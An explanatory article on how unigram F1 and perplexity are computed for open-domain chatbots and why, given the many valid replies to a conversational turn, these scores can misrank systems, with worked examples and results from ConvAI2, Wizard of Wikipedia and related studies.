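# Can unigram F1 and perplexity show that one open-domain chatbot is better than another?

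## What do unigram F1 and perplexity measure in a chatbot?

An open-domain chatbot holds conversations on any topic, with no fixed task to complete. Researchers distinguish this open-domain dialogue from task-oriented dialogue, in which a program books a flight or a restaurant table. Testers can check whether a program booked the right flight, but a chat about dogs or holidays has no outcome to check. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (Roller, Boureau and colleagues, 2020), a position paper from Facebook's AI laboratory, notes that such conversation has no natural reward. It also warns about substitutes such as the number of turns before a user leaves, since a bot that keeps asking for clarification will run up a high count while annoying people.

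So researchers mostly use recorded conversations between people. They cut a conversation off at some point and give a model the earlier turns, called the context. The person's actual next reply is the reference reply, which is the standard for scoring. In one recorded chat, for example, a speaker asks whether the other watches *Game of Thrones*, and the other answers that there isn't much time for TV. That answer is the reference reply, although a fan of the show would have answered differently and just as well.

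Researchers often use two automatic scores, unigram F1 and perplexity, to support claims that one model converses better than another. Unigram F1 measures how many words a model's reply shares with a reference reply. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the reference reply.

### Unigram F1

A unigram is a single word. Before counting, a scoring program normalises both texts. *BOS Summary* (2026), which uses the score on a question-answering benchmark, spells out the usual recipe: the program puts everything in lower case, removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces. It then counts the words that the two texts have in common, ignoring their order, and works out three numbers:

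$$P = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the reply}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is precision and R is recall. If the texts share no words, F1 is 0.

Suppose the person wrote "I love hiking in the mountains" and the model produced "I love cooking". After normalisation, the reference is "i love hiking in mountains" (five words) and the reply is "i love cooking" (three words). They share "i" and "love", so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/5, and F1 is 0.5. If the program had kept "the", the reference would have six words and F1 would drop to 0.44, so two laboratories with slightly different normalisation can get different scores for the same replies.

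F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. The one-word reply "I" has perfect precision against this reference and a recall of 1/5. Its F1 is 0.33, while the ordinary average of its precision and recall is 0.6. To score a whole test set, researchers compute F1 for each context and average the results. Some report this average as a fraction and others as a percentage, so 0.16 in one paper and 16 in another are the same score.

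Dialogue researchers took unigram F1 from question answering. *SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of more than 100,000 reading-comprehension questions, used it alongside the share of answers that matched exactly. F1 suited this task because each test question had at least three human answers, and the scoring program used the one that matched best. One person's answers scored against the others had an F1 of 86.8%, and most of the shortfall came from inessential words ("movement of the monsoon trough" where someone else had written "monsoon trough"). Chat datasets usually offer one reference reply per context, and scores on them are much lower. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) reported that the best F1 among 23 teams in a 2018 chatbot competition was 19.5%.

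### Perplexity

Perplexity comes from language modelling, the prediction of the next word from the words before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", which could easily be followed by "blue" but not by "refrigerator". A language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, where a token is a word or a piece of a word.

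To measure a chatbot's perplexity, researchers do not let it write anything. They feed it the context and then the reference reply, one token at a time, and at each step they record the probability that the model had given to the token that really came next. Whatever the model would have preferred, the recorded token goes in and the process moves on. The name for this is teacher forcing. If the reference replies contain N tokens in all, with $w_t$ standing for each token and $c_t$ for everything before it, then

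$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t \mid c_t)\right)$$

Take a reference reply of five tokens to which a model gives the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. In base 2, the negative logarithms are 1, 2, 1, 3 and 2 bits. They add up to 9 bits, or 1.8 bits per token, and 2 to the power 1.8 is about 3.5. Natural logarithms, with the exponential in the formula, give the same answer. The model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three and a half equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better. A single surprise can weigh heavily: if the fourth token had a probability of 1/1024 instead of 1/8, the perplexity of this reply would rise from 3.5 to 9.2. (Anyone who looks up the definition in the ConvAI2 paper will find the average log-probability without the minus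 sign and the exponential. The values on its leaderboard, such as 16.28 for the winner, are ordinary perplexities.)

Perplexity is averaged over tokens, so it depends on how a model splits text. Suppose a second model splits the same reply into ten smaller pieces and gives the whole reply the same probability, 1/512. Its perplexity is 1.9, lower than the first model's, even though it predicts the reply no better. For this reason, Roller and colleagues warn that perplexities from systems with different vocabularies are hard to compare. Perplexity also can't be computed for some chatbots, such as retrieval systems that pick a reply from a stored list without assigning probabilities to words. F1 can be computed for any system that outputs text.

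### From probabilities to a reply

Decoding turns a model's token probabilities into a reply. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Beam search keeps several partial replies, extends each of them, and outputs the one with the highest overall probability. In practice, people add rules to these methods. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) ran a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters using a beam of 10, a minimum length of 20 tokens, and a ban on repeating any three-token sequence from the context or from the reply so far.

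F1 scores a reply that the model generated, so it depends on both the model and the decoding. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to a reference reply written by someone else, so it doesn't depend on the decoding. If Xu and colleagues had dropped the minimum length, their chatbot's replies would have become shorter and its F1 would probably have changed, but its perplexity would have stayed the same. Roller and colleagues add that a model can give the reference reply a good probability and still almost never output it under beam search.

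### The datasets

Three datasets recur in work on these scores.

The *Game of Thrones* example comes from PersonaChat. For *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) collected 10,907 dialogues between pairs of crowdworkers, each playing a character described by a short list of sentences such as "I like to ski". Messages could be at most 15 words long. ConvAI2, the 2018 competition, reused the data and added a hidden test set of 1,015 new dialogues, so the two datasets are nearly the same.

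Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) built Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of 22,311 dialogues on 1,365 topics. In each dialogue, one speaker, the "wizard", could see Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search system. Before replying, the wizard marked the one sentence that the reply would draw on, or indicated that it would draw on none. Half of the test set covers topics that also occur in the training data, and the other half covers 58 topics that do not.

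Li, Su and colleagues (2017) built *DailyDialog* from 13,118 conversations on websites where learners practise English. The conversations have about eight turns each, and every turn is labelled with its intention and emotion. Many take place in shops or offices, or between friends making plans.

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, such as Wizard of Wikipedia, the model receives outside text to draw on. Choosing which of the supplied sentences to use in the next reply is called knowledge selection. This setting adds a third score, knowledge F1, which is calculated like unigram F1 but compares the reply with the supplied knowledge instead of a reference reply. Dinan and colleagues used a version called Wiki F1, which compares a model's turns with the first ten sentences of the topic's Wikipedia article. On familiar topics, their best generative model scored 30.0 and people in the same role scored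 11.1, but conversation partners rated the people much higher, at 4.13 out of 5 against 2.92 for the model. A high knowledge F1 therefore doesn't show on its own that a chatbot converses well, and the simplest way to get one is to copy the supplied text.

Perplexity, which scores a model's probabilities, and word overlap, which scores the text it produces, can rank two versions of a chatbot in opposite orders. This happened in the first results on DailyDialog, where Li and colleagues reported perplexity and BLEU, an overlap score from machine translation whose single-word version, BLEU-1, is closely related to unigram F1. Pretraining improved one network's perplexity from 59.24 to 37.65 but lowered its BLEU-1 from 0.396 to 0.153. A second network changed in the same directions, though less sharply, and a third improved on both measures.

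### Correlation with human ratings

To find out whether a score says anything about quality, researchers ask people to rate the same replies or the same chatbots and then compute a correlation between the score and the ratings. The two usual measures are Pearson's and Spearman's. For pairs of values x and y, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2\,\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

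Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 only when the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the values, so only their order matters. Suppose five replies have ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and F1 scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Spearman's correlation is 1 because the ratings and scores put the replies in the same order. Pearson's is 0.89 because the last point is above the straight line through the other four.

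It matters a great deal what the pairs are. At reply level, each pair is the score and the rating of a single reply. At system level, each pair is one chatbot's average score and its average rating. The same data can give opposite impressions, as in this invented case with three chatbots and two replies from each:

| Chatbot | First reply: F1, rating | Second reply: F1, rating | Average: F1, rating |
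|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 3 | 0.3, 1 | 0.2, 2 |
| B | 0.2, 4 | 0.4, 2 | 0.3, 3 |
| C | 0.3, 5 | 0.5, 3 | 0.4, 4 |

Pearson's correlation is 1 across the three averages but −0.2 across the six replies. Ranking the chatbots by F1 gives the right order, but choosing the reply with the higher F1 from each chatbot gives the worse reply every time.

The system-level correlation is more relevant to a claim that one chatbot is better than another, but a high value is also easier to get by luck. With only two systems, the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. With three, a score unrelated to quality will put them in the same order as the human ratings one time in six. Systems that range from hopeless to excellent are also easy to rank, so ranking them correctly is little evidence that a metric can separate two models of similar quality, which is the comparison most papers want to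 make. Roller and colleagues make a related point about competitions, where the results shouldn't be expected to separate the entrants clearly if they all train similar models on similar data.

### Why the scores spread

Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015), in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, used perplexity because there was no established automatic way to evaluate chatbots that have no set goal, human judges were expensive, and perplexity was already standard for language models. They wanted coherent dialogue and said it was unclear how well perplexity tracked it. They still expected perplexity to separate good models from bad ones, because optimising for it had worked well in translation, speech recognition and image captioning.

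Perplexity is also easy to compute. A generative chatbot learns by lowering its average negative log-probability on the replies in its training data, and perplexity is the exponential of the same quantity on held-out replies. F1 needs only a few lines of code. Anyone can recompute either score years later on the same contexts and, given the same replies, get the same number. Human ratings are harder to reuse. Roller and colleagues point out that the pool of raters changes over time, so a fair comparison usually requires paying for new ratings of the old systems too.

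By 2018 these scores were standard. Zhang and colleagues chose perplexity, F1 and hits@1 for PersonaChat. Hits@1 is the share of contexts in which a model picks the reference reply out of 20 candidates. The ConvAI2 competition kept all three measures. Its organisers wanted a common test that would make chatbots directly comparable, and they published the scoring code. They ranked the 23 teams by each team's best placing on any of the three measures, and only the top seven could go on to be judged by people in conversation.

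The practice continues in 2026. In *PsyAgent*, Meng and Chen (2026) condition a language model on a detailed personality profile. In one test, they compared four models on the ConvAI2 validation set, each with the original character sentences and with the new profile instead. The profile lowered perplexity for every model, by between 0.3 and 1.3, and raised F1 by between 0.003 and 0.008. These differences are small, and the table gives no margins of error. The paper's human raters judged conversations based on a different benchmark's characters.

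The best F1 in that comparison was 0.163, from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. This is lower than the 0.191 that the winner of ConvAI2's automatic round, an entry from the company Hugging Face, scored on the validation set in 2018. The older system is unlikely to have been the better conversationalist. It probably scored higher because Hugging Face trained it on PersonaChat, while Meng and Chen only prompted their models. A model that has learned to write like PersonaChat's crowdworkers will share more words with their replies.

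## How many different replies can be right at one point in a conversation?

Unigram F1 and perplexity both score a chatbot against one person's reply. But if someone says "I love pizza", one friend might answer that pizza comes from Naples and another that Hawaiian pizza comes from Canada, and each could put it in dozens of ways. Dialogue researchers call this the one-to-many relation, since one context admits many valid replies. It holds at the knowledge level, because there are many facts worth bringing up, and at the response level, because a reply that uses any one of them can be worded in many ways.

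### Facts and wordings

Let c be the context, r a reply and k the fact that the reply draws on. Then p(k|c) is the probability that a person picks fact k in that context, and p(r|c,k) is the probability that they word the reply as r once they have picked it. The probability of a reply is the sum over all the facts that could have led to it:

$$p(r\mid c)=\sum_k p(k\mid c)\,p(r\mid c,k)$$

Suppose half of the people who answer "I love pizza" bring up Naples, 30% mention that pepperoni is the favourite American topping, and 20% mention that Hawaiian pizza is Canadian. The middle columns of the table show how likely people who pick a given fact are to use each wording.

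| Reply | Naples (0.5) | Pepperoni (0.3) | Hawaiian (0.2) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza comes from Naples, you know. | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| I'd love to try the original in Naples. | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Did you know it started out in Naples? | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Pepperoni is America's favourite topping. | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Americans order pepperoni more than anything. | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
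| People have strong feelings about toppings. | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| Hawaiian pizza is Canadian, of all things. | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

The reply about strong feelings could come from either topping fact, so its probability is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.14.

All seven replies are fine. If two people answer independently, the chance that they use the same fact is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and the chance that they give exactly the same reply is about 0.15. So a model that talked just like these people would match the recorded fact 38% of the time and the recorded reply 15% of the time. A model that always said "Pizza comes from Naples, you know" would match the fact 50% of the time and the exact reply 20% of the time, but it would be a duller conversation partner. Real contexts allow far more than three facts and seven replies, so matches are rarer in practice.

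### From hidden intentions to lists of facts

The split into two steps goes back to Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017), in *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*. They wanted to know why chatbots kept producing dull replies such as "I don't know". Their explanation was that the earlier turns don't settle what comes next, because the reply also depends on things that nobody wrote down, such as the speaker's hobbies. They put all of these into a latent variable z, a quantity that a model has to infer because it does not appear in the data. With x for the reply, they wrote

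$$p(x,z\mid c)=p(x\mid z,c)\,p(z\mid c)$$

Their model first draws a value of z that suits the context, then writes a reply that suits both z and the context. Summing over every possible z gives the formula above with z in place of k (strictly an integral, because z is continuous).

One study used 2,400 recorded telephone conversations, which gave only one real reply per context. To find other valid replies, the researchers looked up similar moments in other calls on the same topic and borrowed what people had said there. After filtering, each context had an average of 6.69 extra replies. Together with the real reply, these covered an average of 4.2 different dialogue acts, or kinds of conversational move, such as a statement, a question or a listener's "uh-huh". Both averages are rough, since the filtering program agreed with human experts only 71% of the time and the program that labelled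 the acts was 77.3% accurate. Still, if a caller typically had about four kinds of move available, the number of valid replies must be much larger, since each kind leaves room for different facts and wordings.

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, k is one sentence from a list that the speaker could see, so it is no longer hidden in the same way. Kim, Ahn and Kim (2020), in *Sequential Latent Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, wrote the probability of a reply as a sum over the sentences in that list, and let the choice at each turn depend on the choices at earlier turns. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Zero-Resource Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, added another variable for how much of the chosen fact the reply uses. One speaker who picks the Naples sentence might recite it, while another might only say that Naples sounds lovely.

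### Why translation and question answering are different

In translation, the source sentence fixes most of the content, so two translators may choose different words but have to say the same thing. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, contrasted this with the question "What are you going to do?", to which "having lunch", "watching movies" and "sleeping" are equally plausible replies with different meanings. They trained the same type of network on both tasks, and it scored a BLEU of 27.2 on English-to-German translation and 1.84 on film dialogue. When only single-word matches were counted, the scores were 60.2 and 15.1.

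Not all of that gap comes from the openness of dialogue, because the network had 5.8 million translation pairs to learn from and only 221,000 dialogue pairs. So Wei and colleagues also tried to create the openness artificially by shuffling some of the German sentences in the translation data, so that a source sentence no longer had one fixed target. As they shuffled more, the translations got shorter, from 98.9% of the length of the human ones with no shuffling to 92.6% with three-quarters of the data shuffled and 74.0% with all of it. The film-dialogue network's replies were 81.3% as long as the human ones. This is decent evidence that the lack of a fixed target can by itself make a network's output shorter. Shuffling imitates dialogue imperfectly, though, because a shuffled German sentence is a wrong translation, while an alternative reply in a chat is usually a good one.

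Question answering over a text is also more constrained than chat, because the question and the passage determine the answer and only its wording can vary. This holds even when the questions form a conversation. In *CoQA* (2018), a dataset of conversational questions about passages, people scored an F1 of 88.8%. The best system scored 65.4%, more than three times the best F1 in the ConvAI2 chat competition of the same year.

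### Guessing which fact a person used

Kim and colleagues directly tested how open the choice of knowledge is in Wizard of Wikipedia, where the wizard picks from a pool of about 67 sentences on average. They gave annotators the pool and a conversation up to the wizard's turn, and asked them to identify the sentence the wizard had most likely used. Annotators did this both with and without seeing the wizard's reply. The researchers also gave the task to BERT, a language model they had trained on the dataset.

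| Who guessed | Right without the reply | Right with the reply |
|---|---|---|
| People | 17.1% | 83.7% |
| BERT | 23.4% | 78.2% |
| Random choice | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The test counted a pick as wrong whenever it differed from the wizard's, even if it would have made a good reply, so the 17.1% score doesn't show that people are bad at choosing facts. If each context had one clearly best sentence, careful readers would mostly have picked the same one as the wizard. They were good at matching sentences to replies, getting 83.7% right once they could see what the wizard had said. The pizza example shows the same pattern. Someone who knew all the probabilities in the table and always made the best guess would name the right fact 50% of the time before seeing the reply and 94% of the time afterwards, only because the reply reveals which fact was chosen.

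People also did about six times better than chance without seeing the reply, so the context does narrow the choice. BERT probably scored slightly higher because it was trained on thousands of wizards' choices and learned their habits. When Kim and colleagues also told BERT which sentences the wizard had used in earlier turns, its score without the reply rose only from 23.4% to 27.3%.

The human test covered just 20 dialogues. If each supplied about five choices, there were roughly 100, and the 17.1% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. That is too wide to tell whether BERT guesses better than people, but the jump to 83.7% is far too large to be due to chance.

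A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody rated the annotators' "wrong" picks. Kim and colleagues saw no point in asking people to judge knowledge selection, because any of the sentences could be fine. That overstates it, although annotators of WOW++, a later extension of the dataset, marked an average of eight sentences per turn as usable.

Some misses in tests like this are just mistakes. In *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016) showed people a conversation and five possible next lines, one real and four taken at random from other conversations. Crowdworkers picked the real line 65.9% of the time for film dialogue and 74.1% for Twitter, against 20% by chance. Eight computer science students, who took about 50% longer over the survey, scored 69.7% and 88.4%, so haste explains some of the crowdworkers' errors, at least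 on Twitter. The scores are much higher than 17.1% because most random lines don't fit a conversation at all, even one with many valid replies, while every sentence in a wizard's pool comes from an article that a search system had retrieved for that conversation.

### Asking language models for a set of replies

Researchers can also find out how many replies a context allows by writing several and checking them. In *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, Lee, Lee and Gan (2025) took 600 contexts from DailyDialog and had five language models write one reply each to every context. They then checked the replies by hand and edited any that were incoherent. In one context, a couple whose wedding plans have gone wrong learn that the airline is offering a discounted honeymoon package, and the speaker trails off before naming the place. The guesses in the five replies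 are the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii.

They then tested whether a single model could produce five different replies to a context. To measure variety automatically, they compared every pair of replies in a set in two ways:

- Jaccard similarity is the number of words the two replies share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. "A heavy downpour is happening" and "There's a strong rainfall occurring" share only "a" out of nine words, so their similarity is 0.11.
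- BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by meaning, so it should rate those two sentences as much closer.

Lower averages mean more variety. Two automatic measures of quality tested whether a reply fit its context. Five native English speakers also counted how many of the five replies differed in meaning, how many differed in wording, and how many made sense.

When the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 wrote five replies to the same context independently, raters counted an average of 2.67 distinct meanings among them. When it wrote the replies one at a time, with the earlier ones in view and an instruction to differ from them, the count rose to 4.66. Almost the same number of replies made sense under both methods, 4.88 and 4.89 out of five. TinyLlama, a much smaller model, went from 1.89 distinct meanings to 3.70, but only about four of its five replies made sense under either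 method.

With the larger model, then, the extra variety did not reduce coherence. Raters could count at most five replies, so 4.66 suggests that these contexts allowed more than five. The experiment did not measure how likely a person would be to give any of them. A model instructed to give different replies may produce acceptable ones that hardly anyone would choose, and those have a tiny p(r|c).

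### People vary more than models do

Counting a model's replies can also miss many that people would give. In *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), eight of the researchers each answered 100 open prompts. Asked to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, they suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. Five samples from GPT-4o included three versions of "Silver Mist". The eight researchers also recommended eight different cars as the best buy of 2023, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times. All eight worked or studied at the same institution, so a broader group would probably have varied more.

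Across the whole benchmark, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers in ten tries and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. A trained classifier, which agreed with human labels 79% of the time, decided which answers counted as distinct. Like Lee, Lee and Gan, the *NoveltyBench* researchers got much more variety by keeping the earlier answers in view and asking for a different one. That brought three leading models of the time roughly level with the eight people. Distinct answers aren't necessarily valid, though. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B averaged the most distinct answers, 6.74 in ten tries, but scored lower than GPT-4o on a measure that also counted quality.

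In the largest study of this kind, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open prompts. They turned every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's replies to the same prompt was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Replies from different models were nearly as similar.

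Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 0.8 is a poor cut-off. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also scored above it, because answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as those pairs, so some of the repetition is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the rest used many other images, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier.

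They also point out that Jiang and colleagues never collected human answers, so their data can't show that models vary less than people. *NoveltyBench* did have human answers, but only from eight people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) offers some further support. It summarises a study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' answers to standard creativity tests resemble one another much more than people's do, even after allowing for differences in the structure of the answers.

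### Some turns have few valid replies

Many turns aren't open. If someone asks what year the war ended, there is one right answer. Researchers who stress the one-to-many relation accept this. Kim and colleagues claim that a speaker can pick any fact, except in reply to a direct question. Zhao and colleagues compare two telephone calls to show how much the number of suitable replies can vary. In one, a caller asks whether people in Georgia do a lot of recycling, and the other person could answer in many ways. In the second, a caller is halfway through explaining how parents find child care, and the listener can do little except say "uh-huh".

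Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, tried to measure this. For each utterance in DailyDialog, they computed the entropy of the replies that followed it. Entropy is zero if the same reply always follows, and it rises as the replies become more numerous and more evenly spread. "What did you do today?" should have high entropy and "What color is the sky?" low entropy. "How old are you?" is in between, because the answers differ but are all of one kind.

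About 87% of utterances had an entropy of zero, mostly because they occurred only once. An open question that appears once in a dataset therefore gets the same entropy as a question about the colour of the sky, which has few sensible answers. To reduce this problem, Csaky and colleagues grouped utterances with similar meanings, so that the many versions of "How are you?" counted together.

It's hard to say what share of turns are open. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort short, single-turn requests that people had typed into a chatbot, and found 26,070 open-ended ones and 8,817 closed ones. *NoveltyBench* drew on the same collection and found that the vast majority of prompts did not allow several valid answers. The two teams filtered the collection differently, and the result depends on what counts as open. These were also requests to an assistant, and friendly chat may have a different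 mix.

In a closed turn, a single k has nearly all the probability, but p(r|c,k) can still be spread over many wordings. The listener in the child care call could have said "yeah" or "um-hum" instead of "uh-huh", and the three have no words in common. Word overlap is a safer measure for factual questions, because a correct answer usually has to contain a particular name or number. Average F1 over a chat dataset mixes factual questions with open turns. If one model beats another by a point, the gain may come from the factual questions, where the reference reply is a fair standard, or from the open turns, where it is one person's choice among many.

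## Why can a good reply score low on unigram F1 and a bad one score high?

Unigram F1 depends only on which words two texts share, so a reply can score high by using the reference's words to mean something else, and low by giving a good answer in other words. Zhang and Traum (2026) made up an example of each in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*. In the first, the reference is "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year", and the model's reply only changes "Yes" to "No". Eight of the nine words match, so F1 is 88.9%. In the second, the reference is "I enjoy visiting Disney World annually", and the model answers "Yeah, we go there every year" and adds that it's a favourite trip. The reply and the reference mean nearly the same thing but share no words, so F1 is 0.

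Such mistakes don't reliably cancel out over thousands of replies, because they aren't random. F1 consistently gives higher scores to replies with words that are likely to be in the reference, and a text can contain plenty of those without making sense.

### How nonsense beats a perfect speaker

If a reply has m words, the reference has n, and they share s, then precision is s/m, recall is s/n, and the formula for F1 simplifies to

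$$F_1=\frac{2s}{m+n}$$

Suppose ten replies are equally likely at some point in a conversation, each has eight words, and no word occurs in more than one of them. The dataset contains one of these replies as the reference. A perfect speaker, who picks among the ten exactly as people do, matches the reference one time in ten and scores 1. The other nine times the score is 0, so the speaker averages 0.1. Stringing together two words from each reply produces twenty words of gibberish, but two of them are always in the reference, so the F1 is always 2 × 2 / (20 + 8), or 0.14. A string of all eighty words would score 0.18, the highest average any text can get in this example.

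Real replies share words such as "you" and "is", which makes it easier for nonsense to score well. The next table shows the average scores of different ways of answering "I love pizza" when the reference is one of the seven replies in the earlier table, with the probabilities given there.

| What the model says | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| One of the seven replies, each as often as people say it | 0.21 |
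| Always "Americans order pepperoni more than anything." | 0.12 |
| Always "Pizza comes from Naples, you know." | 0.31 |
| Always "You know pizza in Naples is pepperoni." | 0.34 |

The last sentence is false and nobody would say it, but it scores higher than all seven sensible replies. It combines the words most likely to appear in the reference, from "Naples" (probability 0.5) and "you" and "know" (0.35 each) down to "pepperoni" (0.24). A model that talks exactly like the people in the example scores well below a model that always gives the same good reply, and even further below the false sentence.

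A simple rule tells us which words are worth adding. Suppose that all the references have the same length n, and that a string of m words shares S words with them on average. Its average F1 is 2S/(m+n). If we add a new word that occurs in the reference with probability q, the average becomes 2(S+q)/(m+n+1), which is higher whenever

$$q>\frac{S}{m+n}$$

The right-hand side is half of the current average F1. Scores on chat datasets are often around 0.2, so adding any word with more than a one-in-ten chance of being in the reference raises the score. Common words easily exceed this threshold, but specific words such as "Hawaiian", which often make a reply interesting, usually don't.

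Chatbots aren't normally trained directly on F1, so they won't necessarily drift towards incoherent strings of words. But researchers do use F1 to tune them. For example, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, tried to pick their chatbots' beam size and minimum reply length by F1 on validation data. When two settings are otherwise similar, this method will favour the one that produces more predictable wording.

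### Nonsense and parrots in published results

During the automatic round of ConvAI2, the 2018 chatbot competition, Dinan and colleagues discovered that a program could beat every entrant on F1 by answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like", a string of frequent words from the training data. It scored 19.6% on the hidden test set, against 19.5% for Hugging Face, the best of the 17 teams with an F1 score. On the validation set it led by 20.5% to 19.1%. A nine-word reply like this one needs to share only two words with an eleven-word reference to score 20%.

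A program that only repeats what the other person just said can also get much of the best trained model's unigram F1 score. On Wizard of Wikipedia, Kim and colleagues found that repetition scored 14.5 on topics that occur in the training data. A trained network that picks a Wikipedia sentence and writes a reply from it scored 16.9, and a similar network with no access to Wikipedia scored 17.8. On topics that were not in the training data, repetition scored 14.1, which was better than six of the nine trained models in the comparison. The best model, Kim and colleagues' own, scored 19.3 on familiar topics and 16.1 on new ones.

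*Hindsight* (Paranjape, Khattab and colleagues, 2021) found that common words and words already in the conversation could make up as much as 80% of raw F1 on this kind of task. If a speaker mentions dogs, the answer will probably contain "dogs", along with "i", "are" and "to", so a bot that only repeats the speaker's message gets credit for those words.

By the same logic, a model could outscore people, and this happened with BLEU-2, a relative of F1 that counts matching pairs of words as well as single words. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, trained a model on 147 million Reddit exchanges and tested it on 2,208 contexts that each had six human replies. They used five of the replies as references and scored the sixth as if it had come from a chatbot. The human replies had a BLEU-2 of 12.35%, and the model's had 19.18%. They suggested that a well-trained model produces something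 near the middle of all the possible replies, which is closer to the references than one more individual reply is. They didn't conclude that the model was more realistic than people.

Without beam search, the same model scored 14.16%, so about five of its seven points of advantage came from searching for the most probable reply during decoding. Readers didn't always prefer replies with higher overlap. On another Reddit test set, the researchers re-ranked the model's replies to penalise bland ones, which gave a BLEU-2 of 15.68%, below the 17.90% of the human replies. Crowdworkers still seemed to prefer the re-ranked replies. The researchers thought this was because many of the Reddit replies were erratic or relied on memes the crowdworkers didn't know, so a reference reply isn't always a good one.

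### How people ranked the ConvAI2 finalists

Six of the seven teams that qualified for ConvAI2's human round took part in it. Crowdworkers had 100 conversations of four to six turns with each chatbot, and then rated from 1 to 4 how much they had enjoyed talking to it. The organisers adjusted the ratings for how strict or generous each rater was, which didn't change the chatbots' ranking. In the table, a dash means there was no score, and the retrieval baseline is a program from the organisers that picks replies from a stored list.

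| Chatbot | Place in automatic round | F1 (%) | Perplexity | Enjoyment (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | 6 | 17.77 | – | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 1 | 19.5 | 16.28 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | 7 | – | – | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 5 | 16.91 | 29.94 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 3 | 16.01 | 29.01 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 2 | 18.39 | 31.4 | 1.6 |
| Retrieval baseline | – | 11.9 | – | 2.44 |
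| People | – | – | – | 3.48 |

ADAPT Centre had the second-best F1 in the competition, but the raters scored it lowest. Its replies were the longest of any finalist's, at 15.1 words on average, and repeated words the most. The retrieval baseline's F1 was far below every finalist's, but people enjoyed it as much as Little Baby and more than three other finalists. That makes sense if the replies it picks are things people once said, because they can be good conversation and still share few words with what someone said in the test dialogue.

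Hugging Face won the automatic round on all three measures, but the crowdworkers rated Lost in Conversation higher by a statistically significant margin. The organisers then read a random sample of the two teams' conversations, without knowing which was which, and agreed with the crowdworkers. Their main complaint was that Hugging Face's chatbot asked too many questions. Over its 100 conversations, it began a reply with a word like "what" or "who" 107 times, while people did so 12 times. F1 can't detect this because the scoring program takes each reply separately, after a history that two people wrote, and a question that is fine on its own may be annoying after four others.

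Among the five finalists with an F1 score, Spearman's correlation between F1 and enjoyment is 0.2. With only five chatbots, that figure could easily have been much higher or lower, and the organisers thought they had too little data to measure the correlation. They did see some relation between the automatic scores and the ratings, and expected a model with random parameters to do badly on both, but they doubted whether the scores could separate fairly similar models.

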